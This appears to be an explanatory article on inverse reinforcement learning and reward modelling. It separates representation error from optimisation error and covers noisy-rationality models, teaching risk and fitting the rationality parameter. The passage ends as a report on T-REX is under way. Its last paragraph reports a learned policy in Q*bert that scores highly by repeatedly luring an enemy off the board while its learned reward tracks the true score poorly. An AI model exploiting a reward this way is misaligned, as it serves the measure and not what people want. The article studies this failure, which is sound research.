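# Inverse reinforcement learning and human reward functions: representation limits versus optimisation error

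## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and where can it go wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. A program, called the learner, receives a record of behaviour, such as the roads a driver took over a year. It returns a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number, which is higher when the person wants it more. Reward modelling is a related method that learns from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Engineers use these methods when they cannot write the reward function by hand, which is usually the case even for ordinary tasks like clearing a table.

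The inferred reward can be wrong because the learner has no way to express what the person cares about, which is representation error. It can also be wrong because the person pursues what they care about less well than the learner assumes, or in a different way, which is optimisation error. Correcting representation error requires a richer set of candidate rewards, while correcting optimisation error requires a better model of how the person acts.

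### A driver with two routes

For example, a person might drive to work each day by either a short road through town or a long road along a river. The state is everything that affects the choice that morning, here the traffic, the weather and the fuel in the tank. The actions are the two roads. A policy is a rule that gives the driver's action in each state, or the probability of each action, such as "take the river road when it is dry, otherwise the town road" or "take the river road two mornings in three". The reward function assigns a score to each pair of state and action, which might combine the minutes lost, the view and the nuisance of stopping for petrol.

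The driver's choice today affects tomorrow's state, because the long road burns more fuel. The driver's rewards therefore have to be added up over time. Discounting sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t days ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Only today's reward matters when γ is near 0, while a stop for petrol next week counts almost as much as one today when γ is near 1. The states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process, the standard setting for the subject.

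One more quantity does most of the work. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the driver can expect after taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for this morning and p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that tomorrow's state will be s′. The sum is over tomorrow's possible states, and the maximum is over the actions available to the driver in each one. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. The river road can have the higher R today but the lower Q if it leaves the driver with an empty tank on a morning when time is short.

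### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from a policy, or a sample of it, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy.

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked how to find all the performance measures under which a given rule for steering a machine is the best possible. He solved this problem for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. Stuart Russell brought the problem to the machine-learning community in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In his version, the learner must determine the reward an agent is optimising, using measurements of the agent's behaviour and of what it could sense, along with a model of the physical environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,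 gave three algorithms for this. Two require the agent's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes all policies equally good. To choose among these reward functions, they used a rule of thumb that picks the one that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

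Economists had been working on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they converged on closely related formulas. They also report that a team working with Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the routes it recommended improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

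Whether a wrong reward matters depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using the inferred reward to imitate the demonstrator and using it to learn that person's preferences. For imitation, the reward need not match what the person really wanted as long as it helps with imitation, but for learning preferences it must match. The second aim is the reason to distinguish representation error from optimisation error.

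### The noisily rational model

The assumption that people behave optimally soon fails. If the driver takes the town road one morning and the river road another, in what the learner records as the same state, an optimal driver would have to be exactly indifferent between them. People also make mistakes, and their information and reasoning are limited. Rawat and Rust relay a complaint by the machine-learning researcher Brian Ziebart and colleagues about the early methods, which required the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. The complaint is that real demonstrations are noisy, which is optimisation error, and that the features on which the learner builds its reward will miss things the expert cared about, which is a representation limit.

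So the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. The commonest choice is the noisily rational model, also known as Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open in state s and makes the probabilities add up to one. Every action has some chance, and better actions are exponentially more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity the model turns into perfect choice. (Notation varies. Skalse and Abate call β the temperature, and Rawat and Rust write 1/σ for it and keep the letter β for the discount factor.) Taking the ratio of two probabilities gives a form that is easier to reason with:

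log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

How often the driver prefers the river road thus depends on the gap between the two Q values and on nothing else about them.

According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir were in 2007 the first to use this formula for IRL within a likelihood-based method. They treat the randomness as error, assuming that the person intends to take the best action but sometimes fails to. Ziebart and colleagues later derived a variant from the principle of maximum entropy. In their variant, Q accounts for the randomness of the person's future choices, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's Q assumes that the person will choose perfectly after the current action.

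Economists instead derive the formula by assuming that the driver always chooses optimally. Each action carries an extra reward that the driver sees and the analyst does not, such as a friend to wave to on the river road that morning. If these hidden rewards follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel distribution), the driver's choices have exactly the probabilities of the variant with the forward-looking Q. The same formula therefore fits both a person who makes mistakes and one who chooses optimally for reasons the learner cannot see, which is a reason to be cautious about reading β as a measure of human fallibility.

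When the person simply compares two outcomes x and y, there is no future to plan for, and Q gives way to the reward of each outcome. The formula shrinks to

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(x) − R(y)]))

which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 1, equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance of choosing x, a lead of one point gives x about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88 per cent. It is the same behavioural model as before, applied to a choice between two things.

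### Fitting a reward

The usual way to fit a reward is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. For driving data, the learner adjusts the reward's parameters θ in a loop.

1. It takes a trial value of θ, which fixes a reward for every state and action.
2. It solves the driver's planning problem under that reward to obtain Q.
3. It puts Q into the noisily rational formula, which gives a probability for each choice in the record, and multiplies these together to get the likelihood.
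4. It changes θ in the direction that raises the likelihood, and starts again.

In a common special case, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, say minutes on the road, litres of fuel and metres climbed, and θ holds the weights. In the variant of Ziebart and colleagues, the direction of change in the last step is then the discounted total of each feature in the driver's record minus the total expected under the current model. If the driver climbs more than the model predicts, the weight on metres climbed goes up. The loop stops when the two totals agree for every feature. Ziebart and colleagues applied a method from this family to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and the fitted model correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths in a sample held back from the fitting.

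Comparisons are easier to handle because the learner doesn't have to solve a planning problem between updates. It multiplies the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all the recorded preferences and adjusts θ to raise the product. In both settings β multiplies the reward, so the data alone are not enough to distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses inconsistently from one with mild preferences who chooses consistently. The learner has to fix either β or the scale of the reward beforehand.

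Ramachandran and Amir start from a prior distribution over reward functions and use the demonstrations to update it. The output is a probability for each candidate rather than a single best reward, so it shows how uncertain the learner is. The result still depends on the candidates the learner started with and on the formula that links them to behaviour.

### Where error enters

The loop searches only within the learner's reward class, the set of reward functions it can express. Suppose the features are minutes, fuel and hills, and the driver takes the long road for the view. No setting of the weights can represent that preference. The fit will instead attribute the driver's choice to features that correlate with the view, and the learner may infer that the driver likes using fuel. This is representation error. "Capacity" here means how wide a range of reward functions the learner can express.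 The word could also describe how far ahead a person can plan, but limits of that kind count as optimisation error.

An example from Skalse and Abate shows the difference. A traveller can take a direct train, or a route with several changes that is slightly faster unless a connection fails. An ideal planner might choose the route with changes, but someone with ordinary planning ability may well prefer the direct train, because they might make a mistake and the faster route leaves little room for one. Even if the learner can represent a wish to arrive early, it will go wrong if it assumes the traveller is an ideal planner. It may then infer a dislike of changing trains that the traveller does not have.

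The behavioural model is therefore the second place to look for errors. Besides β, it includes a discount factor, an attitude to risk, and an assumption about what the person believes each action will lead to. Most IRL work assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate and are risk-neutral, though Skalse and Abate point to a large body of behavioural research that finds otherwise on both counts. Many economic models also assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which that assumption fails. The researchers could recover the servers' distorted beliefs because the reward was hardly in doubt (one for winning the game and zero for losing it), but few human activities have such a clear reward.

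A person's mistakes harm the inference only when the learner models them wrongly. Suppose the driver misreads the traffic report every Monday and ends up in a jam. If the learner's model accounts for the misreading, the learner can infer which road the driver thought was clear, and Monday's choice is as good evidence as Tuesday's. Otherwise, the learner may infer that the driver prefers congested roads on Mondays. Optimisation error is always a mismatch between the person and the learner's model of the person, so it can also arise when the person makes no mistakes. If the model assumes frequent mistakes, the learner will interpret an unbroken run of good choices as a sign of very strong preferences and overestimate their strength.

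Computation error comes only from the learner, which must solve the planning problem again for every reward it tries and can only approximate the solution in large problems. Limited data is a more familiar source of error. For example, if the learner has no records of a driver in snow, it can infer little about the driver's preferences in those conditions. More records reduce this error, but they cannot correct for a missing feature or a wrong behavioural model, because they only make the learner more confident in the best answer that its features and behavioural model allow.

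Ambiguity survives unlimited data as well, even when the reward class contains the true reward and the behavioural model is exactly right. It means that several reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and alter the reward as follows:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

For the driver, h might rise with the fuel in the tank. The altered reward adds γ·h each evening for the fuel that is left and subtracts h for the same fuel the next morning. Discounted by a day, the subtraction is also γ·h, so the two cancel. Over any sequence of days, only the first morning's subtraction, h(s), remains, and it is the same whichever road the driver takes. Every Q value in state s therefore falls by h(s), so the gaps between actions and the probabilities given by the noisily rational formula stay the same. Nobody can tell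 R from R′ using any record of this driver on these roads, although R′ makes the driver appear to care about a full tank for its own sake.

Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which a learner that knows the policy sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. With β at 1 and the forward-looking Q, this reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wanted. It equals the true reward after the same alteration, with the value of each state used as h. A good fit to behaviour, such as the one for the Pittsburgh taxis, is therefore evidence about the policy but much weaker evidence about the reward.

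Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it. Once the environment changes, the bonus no longer cancels out. If the long road is resurfaced and then takes less fuel to drive, the bonus still reflects the old probabilities, so R and R′ can recommend different roads. A change of environment can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's reward is identifiable up to a constant if the learner observes the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. The proof assumes the behavioural model is correct, so a learner that watches the driver before and after the resurfacing still has to be right about how the driver chooses.

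## What if the learner cannot represent the person's reward?

Suppose the learner's behavioural model is right and only its reward class is wrong. The person cares about something that no reward in the class can express, so the learner returns the best substitute it has. How far this substitute falls short depends on the form of the class. Researchers have worked out the shortfall most fully for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

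### Weighted sums and feature matching

Let φ(s) be a list of k numbers between 0 and 1 that describe state s, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. The reward is then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

and the learner only has to find the weights w. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down the weights for driving well. They showed that a learner can perform about as well as an expert without finding the expert's weights either. The argument has four steps.

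1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total of rewards. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the weights come out of the total, and the value equals w · μ(π). Here μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, which Abbeel and Ng call the feature expectations.
2. The expert's true weights w* are unknown, but the learner can estimate the expert's feature totals μ_E from recorded behaviour.
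3. Suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose totals lie within a distance ε of μ_E. The two policies then differ in true value by |w* · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)|, which is at most the length of w* times ε. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that this length is at most 1, so the difference is at most ε.
4. Step 3 works for any weights of that length, so the learner doesn't need to know which ones are the expert's.

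To find π̃, the algorithm finds weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is below ε. A random mixture of the listed policies then has feature totals close enough to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for it to succeed with probability 1−δ. This number grows slightly faster than k, the number of features.

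Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a driving simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The program imitated all five, including a style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In another style, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, running into any in the way. The weights behind the chosen policy for that style were 0.81 for the middle lane and 0.009 for collisions. The positive collision weight would mean that the driver slightly liked crashes, when in fact the driver was only ignoring them. Abbeel and Ng guarantee nothing about the weights, and Rawat and Rust point out more generally that matching feature totals is enough for imitation but does not identify the weights.

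The first step of the argument requires the true reward to lie in the reward class. If the true reward is w* · φ(s) + r(s), where r is a leftover that the features cannot express, the feature totals miss part of a policy's value. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner's performance then falls short of the expert's by no more than a constant times the largest leftover in any state, which they call a graceful degradation. But the constant can be large. A leftover of at most 0.01 per step adds up to at most 0.01/(1−γ) in total, and two policies can differ by twice that. With γ at 0.99, the value in their grid experiments, the loss can reach 2 points on a scale where the best possible total is 100. If a driver takes the river road for the view, the leftover on that road is large, so the guarantee is weak even if the features describe every other road perfectly.

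### Teaching risk

The size of the leftover doesn't show which missing features matter. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a measure that does, the teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is w* · φ(s), with weights of length exactly 1, and that the learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). The matrix A, which they call the learner's worldview, may delete some features or blend several into one. The teaching risk is

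ρ(A; w*) = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that the learner cannot detect. The risk is therefore the most the true reward can change when the features move one unit in a direction the learner cannot detect. It is 0 when nothing relevant to the reward is hidden from the learner, and 1 when everything relevant is hidden.

Suppose a driver cares about time saved and the view, with weights (0.6, 0.8), but the learner records only time saved. Then A = (1 0), and the changes the learner cannot detect have the form (0, t). Such a change alters the true reward by 0.8t. Since t is at most 1, the teaching risk is 0.8. If the driver's policy has feature totals of (5, 8) and the learner's has (5, 2), the learner has matched the driver on everything it can observe. But the driver's policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.4, while the learner's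 is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6.

The gap of 4.8 is the risk, 0.8, times the distance of 6 between the two lists of totals. Haug and colleagues proved that it can never be larger than this product when the match is perfect in the learner's worldview. If the learner matches the totals only to within ε, the gap is smaller than

ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a change at right angles to the hidden ones. More demonstrations can shrink the first term, but they leave the second where it was.

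The risk depends on what the person cares about as well as on how many features are missing. A learner that records only the sum of time saved and view also has one number instead of two, but its risk is only 0.14 because it misses only equal trades of one feature for the other, and this driver values the two almost equally.

A hidden feature can also change which demonstrations are best. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and a learner that can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. To this learner, an expert who hurries to the right-hand end and stays there looks the same as one who hurries to the left-hand end, where the reward is lowest. In the worst case, the learner does better if the expert demonstrates a mediocre policy that moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. The learner may still copy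 the mirror image of that policy, but it would lose less reward than by staying at the left-hand end.

A positive teaching risk can also make an optimal person look suboptimal, so that representation error appears in the learner's fit as optimisation error. Haug and colleagues proved that, if the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, a truly optimal policy is then suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, apart from trivial ones such as zero everywhere. In a finite problem the set has corners, and a policy at a corner can remain optimal when the weights change slightly, so a small risk may do no harm. Haug and colleagues also give an upper bound on how suboptimal the policy must look under the most favourable reward, but the bound is uninformative once the risk exceeds about 0.71, because it is then larger than any possible shortfall.

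Haug and colleagues ran experiments on grids with 100 features, giving learners random worldviews of every size from 1 to 100 dimensions. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as the theory predicts. Learners with a fairly high risk still often did well, and Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative. The bound allows for the worst policy that matches the demonstrations, but a learner may find a better one. High risk did the least harm when discounting was weak, because a learner that knows of one distant rewarding place then has time to reach it.

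They also used the risk to choose which features to add. In each round, a teacher gave the learner the feature that reduced its risk the most. This worked much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner with each candidate feature. But the teacher has to know w* to compute the risk, and in most uses of IRL w* is what the learner is trying to find. Teaching risk is therefore more useful for understanding representation error than for measuring it in a real person.

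### Neural-network rewards

A designer can make the reward class so large that it probably contains the true reward, rather than choose features one by one. Abbeel and Ng noted that a separate feature for every state-action pair could represent any reward. They also called for methods that learn non-linear rewards and build features automatically.

A driver who likes the river road only in dry weather has a non-linear reward. A weighted sum with one weight for the river and another for rain can't express it, because rain has to cancel the appeal of one road without changing the appeal of the others. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that takes the features as input and returns a reward. For each trial reward, the method computes how often the noisily rational model would visit each state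 and subtracts this from the number of visits in the record. The difference shows whether the state's reward should go up or down, and backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, turns it into changes in the network's parameters. The older method is a special case in which the network has a single linear layer.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on grid problems, using demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. They report that it matched the best existing methods on an established benchmark and beat them on a new one, where the reward depended on the features in a more complicated way. The random actions tested how well the network tolerates noise, which the noisily rational model already allows for, but not how well it tolerates errors that recur in the same direction.

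A network can combine its inputs in new ways, but it can't supply a missing input. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) therefore dropped hand-made features and gave the network a robot's raw state. The network learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Solving the whole planning problem at every step would take too long, so the method improves the robot's policy a little under the current cost, uses the resulting movements to update the cost, and repeats. One robot learned from human demonstrations to place a dish gently in a rack. Finn and colleagues report substantial gains over earlier methods on simulated and real tasks.

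They also warn that such a flexible network lacks the structure that well-chosen features impose, and they had to add constraints to compensate. When a task is too complex for a few demonstrations to yield a cost that is good everywhere, they suggest keeping the learned policy instead. That is sensible if the aim is imitation, but it does not tell us what the person wanted.

### Learning features from people

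A richer reward class needs more data because it contains more explanations of the same behaviour. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop. The person may want to keep liquid away from the laptop, but could also just prefer an upright cup or a curved path. A learner with a few suitable features can tell these explanations apart from very few demonstrations, while a network that reads the raw state needs many varied ones. Abbeel and Ng had earlier found a milder form of this effect when their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations after they told it which of 64 regions of a grid carried any reward.

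Bobu and colleagues address this by asking people to teach each feature separately. To teach "close to the laptop", a person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away, producing a series of states, called a feature trace, in which the feature steadily decreases. Each state should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in one of their experiments, gives 465 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the same formula that reward modelling applies to preferences. The robot then learns how much weight to give each feature from ordinary demonstrations or from corrections, where the person pushes the arm while it moves. It can also ask for a new feature when its existing features don't explain a correction well, though detecting this is a separate problem.

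Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real arm with seven joints. Its raw state had 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Four traces were enough for simple features such as the distance to the table, while a feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. The robot still needed some help with representation. Irrelevant correlations made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, so they used only the kind of data that each feature required.

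Bobu and colleagues next compared their method with a neural-network reward of the type developed by Wulfmeier and Finn. In three tasks, the true reward depended on one feature that the robot knew and one that it did not. Their method received up to ten traces, and the network received up to ten full demonstrations, which were about twice as long. Learning the missing feature first gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data. The network's error did not fall steadily with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. Bobu and colleagues think the network was probably overfitting, or treating accidents of the demonstrations as part of the reward, though they allow that much more data might have fixed this.

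The advantage was smaller when the robot started with no features. For a reward that depended only on the distance to the table, the network eventually matched the other method. When the reward combined two or three features, the network fell behind, even though it had 20 or 30 demonstrations and the other method had only two or three, plus ten traces per feature.

All of these traces came from experts. Bobu and colleagues also recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds, who gave traces by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The features they taught were far better than random ones and not statistically significantly different from the experts', though a study this small could easily miss a difference. Rewards learned with these features were still better than the network's when the robot lacked only one feature. When the robot had to build the whole reward from them, the advantage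 was no longer reliable. The network's demonstrations came from an expert using the real arm, which put the participants at a disadvantage in the comparison.

The participants also knew which features to teach. Someone correcting a robot at home would first have to work out what was bothering them, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Feature traces reduce representation error only for features that people can both identify and demonstrate.

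### Mistakes that look like wishes

With a rich reward class, more data will eventually help with a person's random errors, but not with systematic ones. The driver described earlier misreads the traffic report every Monday and ends up in a jam. If the reward can depend only on minutes, fuel and hills, no set of weights can represent a liking for Monday congestion, so the jams remain partly unexplained and distort the weights somewhat. If the reward is a neural network that also receives the day of the week, the best fit may well be a driver who enjoys Monday traffic, and each further Monday makes the learner more confident in that conclusion. A narrow reward class therefore gives some protection against a wrong behavioural model, and a designer who widens the class to reduce representation error gives up some of that protection. Designers of reward models for language models face a similar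 choice when they decide how large to make the reward model.

The opposite mistake is to treat a reasonable choice as an error because the record lacks the reason for it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, apparently identical patients receive B three times as often as A. The noisily rational model with β at 1 explains this ratio by giving B a reward log 3, or about 1.1 points, higher than A's. The learner infers that B is better for everyone and that a quarter of the decisions were poor, although every decision was right. A system that acted on this reward would give B to all the patients who need A.

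Benac and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much information would have to be missing for the experts' choices to look optimal. It first fits an ordinary reward to the recorded data and freezes it. For each patient or episode, it then finds the smallest extra reward, or correction, that would explain the remaining choices. The estimate is the average size of these corrections. The corrections greatly improve the match with the experts' actions, but this is weak evidence because the method fits each correction to those same actions. A better test is whether the corrections grow when the researchers hide more information.

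In the simulated tests, the average correction was larger when more independent information was hidden. In a navigation task, it was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined the expert's route, 1.1 when one such fact governed two decisions, and 2.7 when two independent facts governed them. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers removed more of the patient's state from the record.

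Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real intensive care records of treatment for low blood pressure. With all 14 clinical variables, ordinary IRL matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and the average correction was 5.6. With only the time step, it matched 55 per cent, and the average correction rose to 13.7. Variables that carried little information about treatment barely changed the correction, so the measure seems to respond to relevant information rather than to the number of variables.

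The 5.6 that remains with the full record could reflect things clinicians noticed at the bedside that nobody wrote down, or it could reflect inconsistent or mistaken treatment. The method cannot distinguish between these explanations because it assumes the experts acted almost optimally. Benac and colleagues say the choice depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors more. If some treatments were plain errors, the method would still find a correction for each and count it as missing information.

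## What if the person's choices are noisy?

A driver who occasionally takes the wrong road by accident distorts the inferred reward less than one who misreads the traffic report every Monday. Suppose the river road is worth one point more than the town road and β is 1, so the driver takes the river road on about 73 mornings in 100. With a long enough record, a learner can estimate that proportion and recover the one-point gap by taking the natural logarithm of 73/27.

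A noisy driver makes fewer mistakes as the gap in reward between two roads widens, so the frequency of mistakes shows how large the gap is. A perfect driver would take the better road every morning whether it was better by a tenth of a point or by ten points, so the record would show only which road was better. This difference may be why *Active reward learning from multiple teachers* (Barnett et al., 2023) found that a learner that can choose which teacher to ask often learns more from the less rational ones.

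To turn a frequency into a gap, however, the learner needs a value for β, and it usually has to guess.

### When a wrong β is harmless

If all the data share one β, a wrong guess of its value changes only the scale of the inferred reward. This follows from the definition of Q.

1. Multiply both sides of the equation for Q by β. The result is β·Q(s, a) = β·R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max β·Q(s′, a′), which is the same equation for a person whose reward is β·R.
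2. The noisily rational formula contains only the product β·Q. Behaviour therefore depends on β and R only through the product β·R.
3. Let the person have reward R* and rationality β*, and let the learner assume β̂. The learner reproduces the behaviour exactly when β̂·R̂ = β*·R*, so it can infer R̂ = (β*/β̂)·R*.
4. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

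A learner that assumes a β of 1 for a driver whose β is 2 will thus double every reward and still recommend the right road. The same holds for the variant with the forward-looking Q. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) use this step in a proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, folding β into the reward weights.

Rescaling the reward can make up for a wrong β only if the reward class contains the rescaled reward. This holds for weighted sums with unrestricted weights. If the class fixes the length of the weight vector, a wrong β distorts something other than the scale. The scale also matters if someone later adds the inferred reward to a quantity with its own scale. For example, if a car-pool planner assumes the same β for two passengers and adds up their inferred rewards, it gives more weight to the preferences of the passenger who chooses more consistently.

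### Two sources with different noise

Suppose a driver cares equally about time and scenery, with a weight of 1 on each. The learner gets its data about time from quick questions on a dashboard screen, where β is 1, and its data about scenery from photographs the driver compares at home, where β is 5. When two options differ by one unit, the driver picks the better one 73 per cent of the time on the dashboard and 99.3 per cent of the time at home. The log odds of these choices are 1 and 5, so a learner that assumes β is 1 for both sources estimates that scenery matters five times as much as time.

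This can change the learner's recommendations. Suppose one road saves three more units of time than another but offers one unit less of scenery. It is better by 3 − 1 = 2 points, but the learner computes 3 − 5 = −2 and recommends the other road. Assuming a different common value of β doesn't help, because a β of 2 gives weights of 0.5 and 2.5, which have the same ratio. More answers don't help either, because a driver who really cared five times as much about scenery as about time, and was equally careful everywhere, would produce the same record.

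The learner can break the tie by asking about the same feature through both sources. If the driver also answers some scenery questions on the dashboard, the log-odds of those answers will be close to 1 instead of 5. Comparing the two log-odds gives the ratio of the β values, which is all the learner needs to put the weights in proportion.

### Fitting β for each type of feedback

Researchers have often set β to 1 or another fixed number, whatever kind of feedback they collected. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth fitting a separate value for each kind. They used demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, where a person looks at a robot's planned path and chooses the point at which to stop the robot.

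The simulated person moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward gave each colour a score. In a calibration phase, the person received a known reward and gave feedback as if it were their own. This left β as the only unknown, and the learner chose the value that made the feedback most probable. It used four calibration rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. It then had to infer a new reward from five pieces of feedback.

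Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that is lost by acting on the inferred reward. The fitted values of β were off by only about 0.05 on average, and the regret was close to that of a learner that knew the true β. A learner that always assumed β = 1 did much worse when the person was noisier than that. This is consistent with the rescaling argument, because all the rewards in the experiment had weights of length 1, so the learner could not absorb a wrong β into the scale. With only five pieces of feedback, misplaced confidence also mattered.

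Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. If a person mistakenly picks the worse of two options that differ by one point, a learner that assumes a β of 1 gives that choice a probability of 27 per cent under the true reward, while one that assumes a β of 5 gives it 0.7 per cent. The second learner therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

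They also argue that a low guess is safe with a perfect chooser because the true reward is then a best-fitting answer at any assumed β, but this is not true in general. For example, a driver with weights of 0.8 on time and 0.6 on scenery correctly prefers a unit of time to a unit of scenery. Weights of 1 and 0 have the same length but make that choice more probable, because they widen the gap between the two options from 0.2 points to 1. The simulations are better support for a low guess, which hardly raised the regret but left the inferred weights further from the true ones.

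The value of β also affects which kind of feedback the learner should ask for. In simulations, the learner gained the most information from demonstrations when the person was highly rational and from comparisons when the person was very noisy, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstrator chooses among all the available actions, so a nearly random one will mostly pick something uninformative, whereas a comparison can leave those options out. In one test, the person had a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and knowing this helped mainly because the learner then asked for comparisons.

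Seven people then took part in a study on the same grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant did nothing. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the learner on the fifth.

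Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was largest when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from seven people, with five trials each, so the evidence is weaker than the smallest p-value suggests.

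The method requires people to adopt an assigned reward and pursue it as noisily as they pursue their own. That is plausible for coloured tiles but much less so for a driver's feelings about a river. Ghosal and colleagues suggest fitting β while the reward is still unknown. By the rescaling argument, this can identify only the ratios between the β values, and only if the sources overlap. They also found that a fitted β partly compensates for some systematic biases, but not all.

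### Several people of unequal skill

The amount of noise can also differ from person to person. If a learner pools people's demonstrations and treats them as one expert's, it matches the average of their feature totals. It therefore performs exactly as well as the average demonstrator, as Beliaev and Pedarsani prove for people who contribute equal numbers of demonstrations. To do better, the learner needs some way to tell good demonstrations from bad ones.

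One early solution was to ask for a ranking of the demonstrations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of short clips to train a neural network to give higher total reward to higher-ranked demonstrations. For each of eight Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of a partly trained program by score and hid the score from the network. A second program, trained on the learned reward, outscored the best recording in seven of the games. In Breakout, it scored 221, against 32 for the best recording.

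T-REX needs no estimate of anyone's skill at the game, but it needs someone who can judge the results. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated rankings in which up to about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to rank the Atari recordings, they ordered between 63 and 88 per cent of the pairs correctly, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games.

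T-REX could score highly without having found the right reward. In Q\*bert it scored over 32,000, compared with 800 for the best recording, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The program had found that it could repeatedly earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

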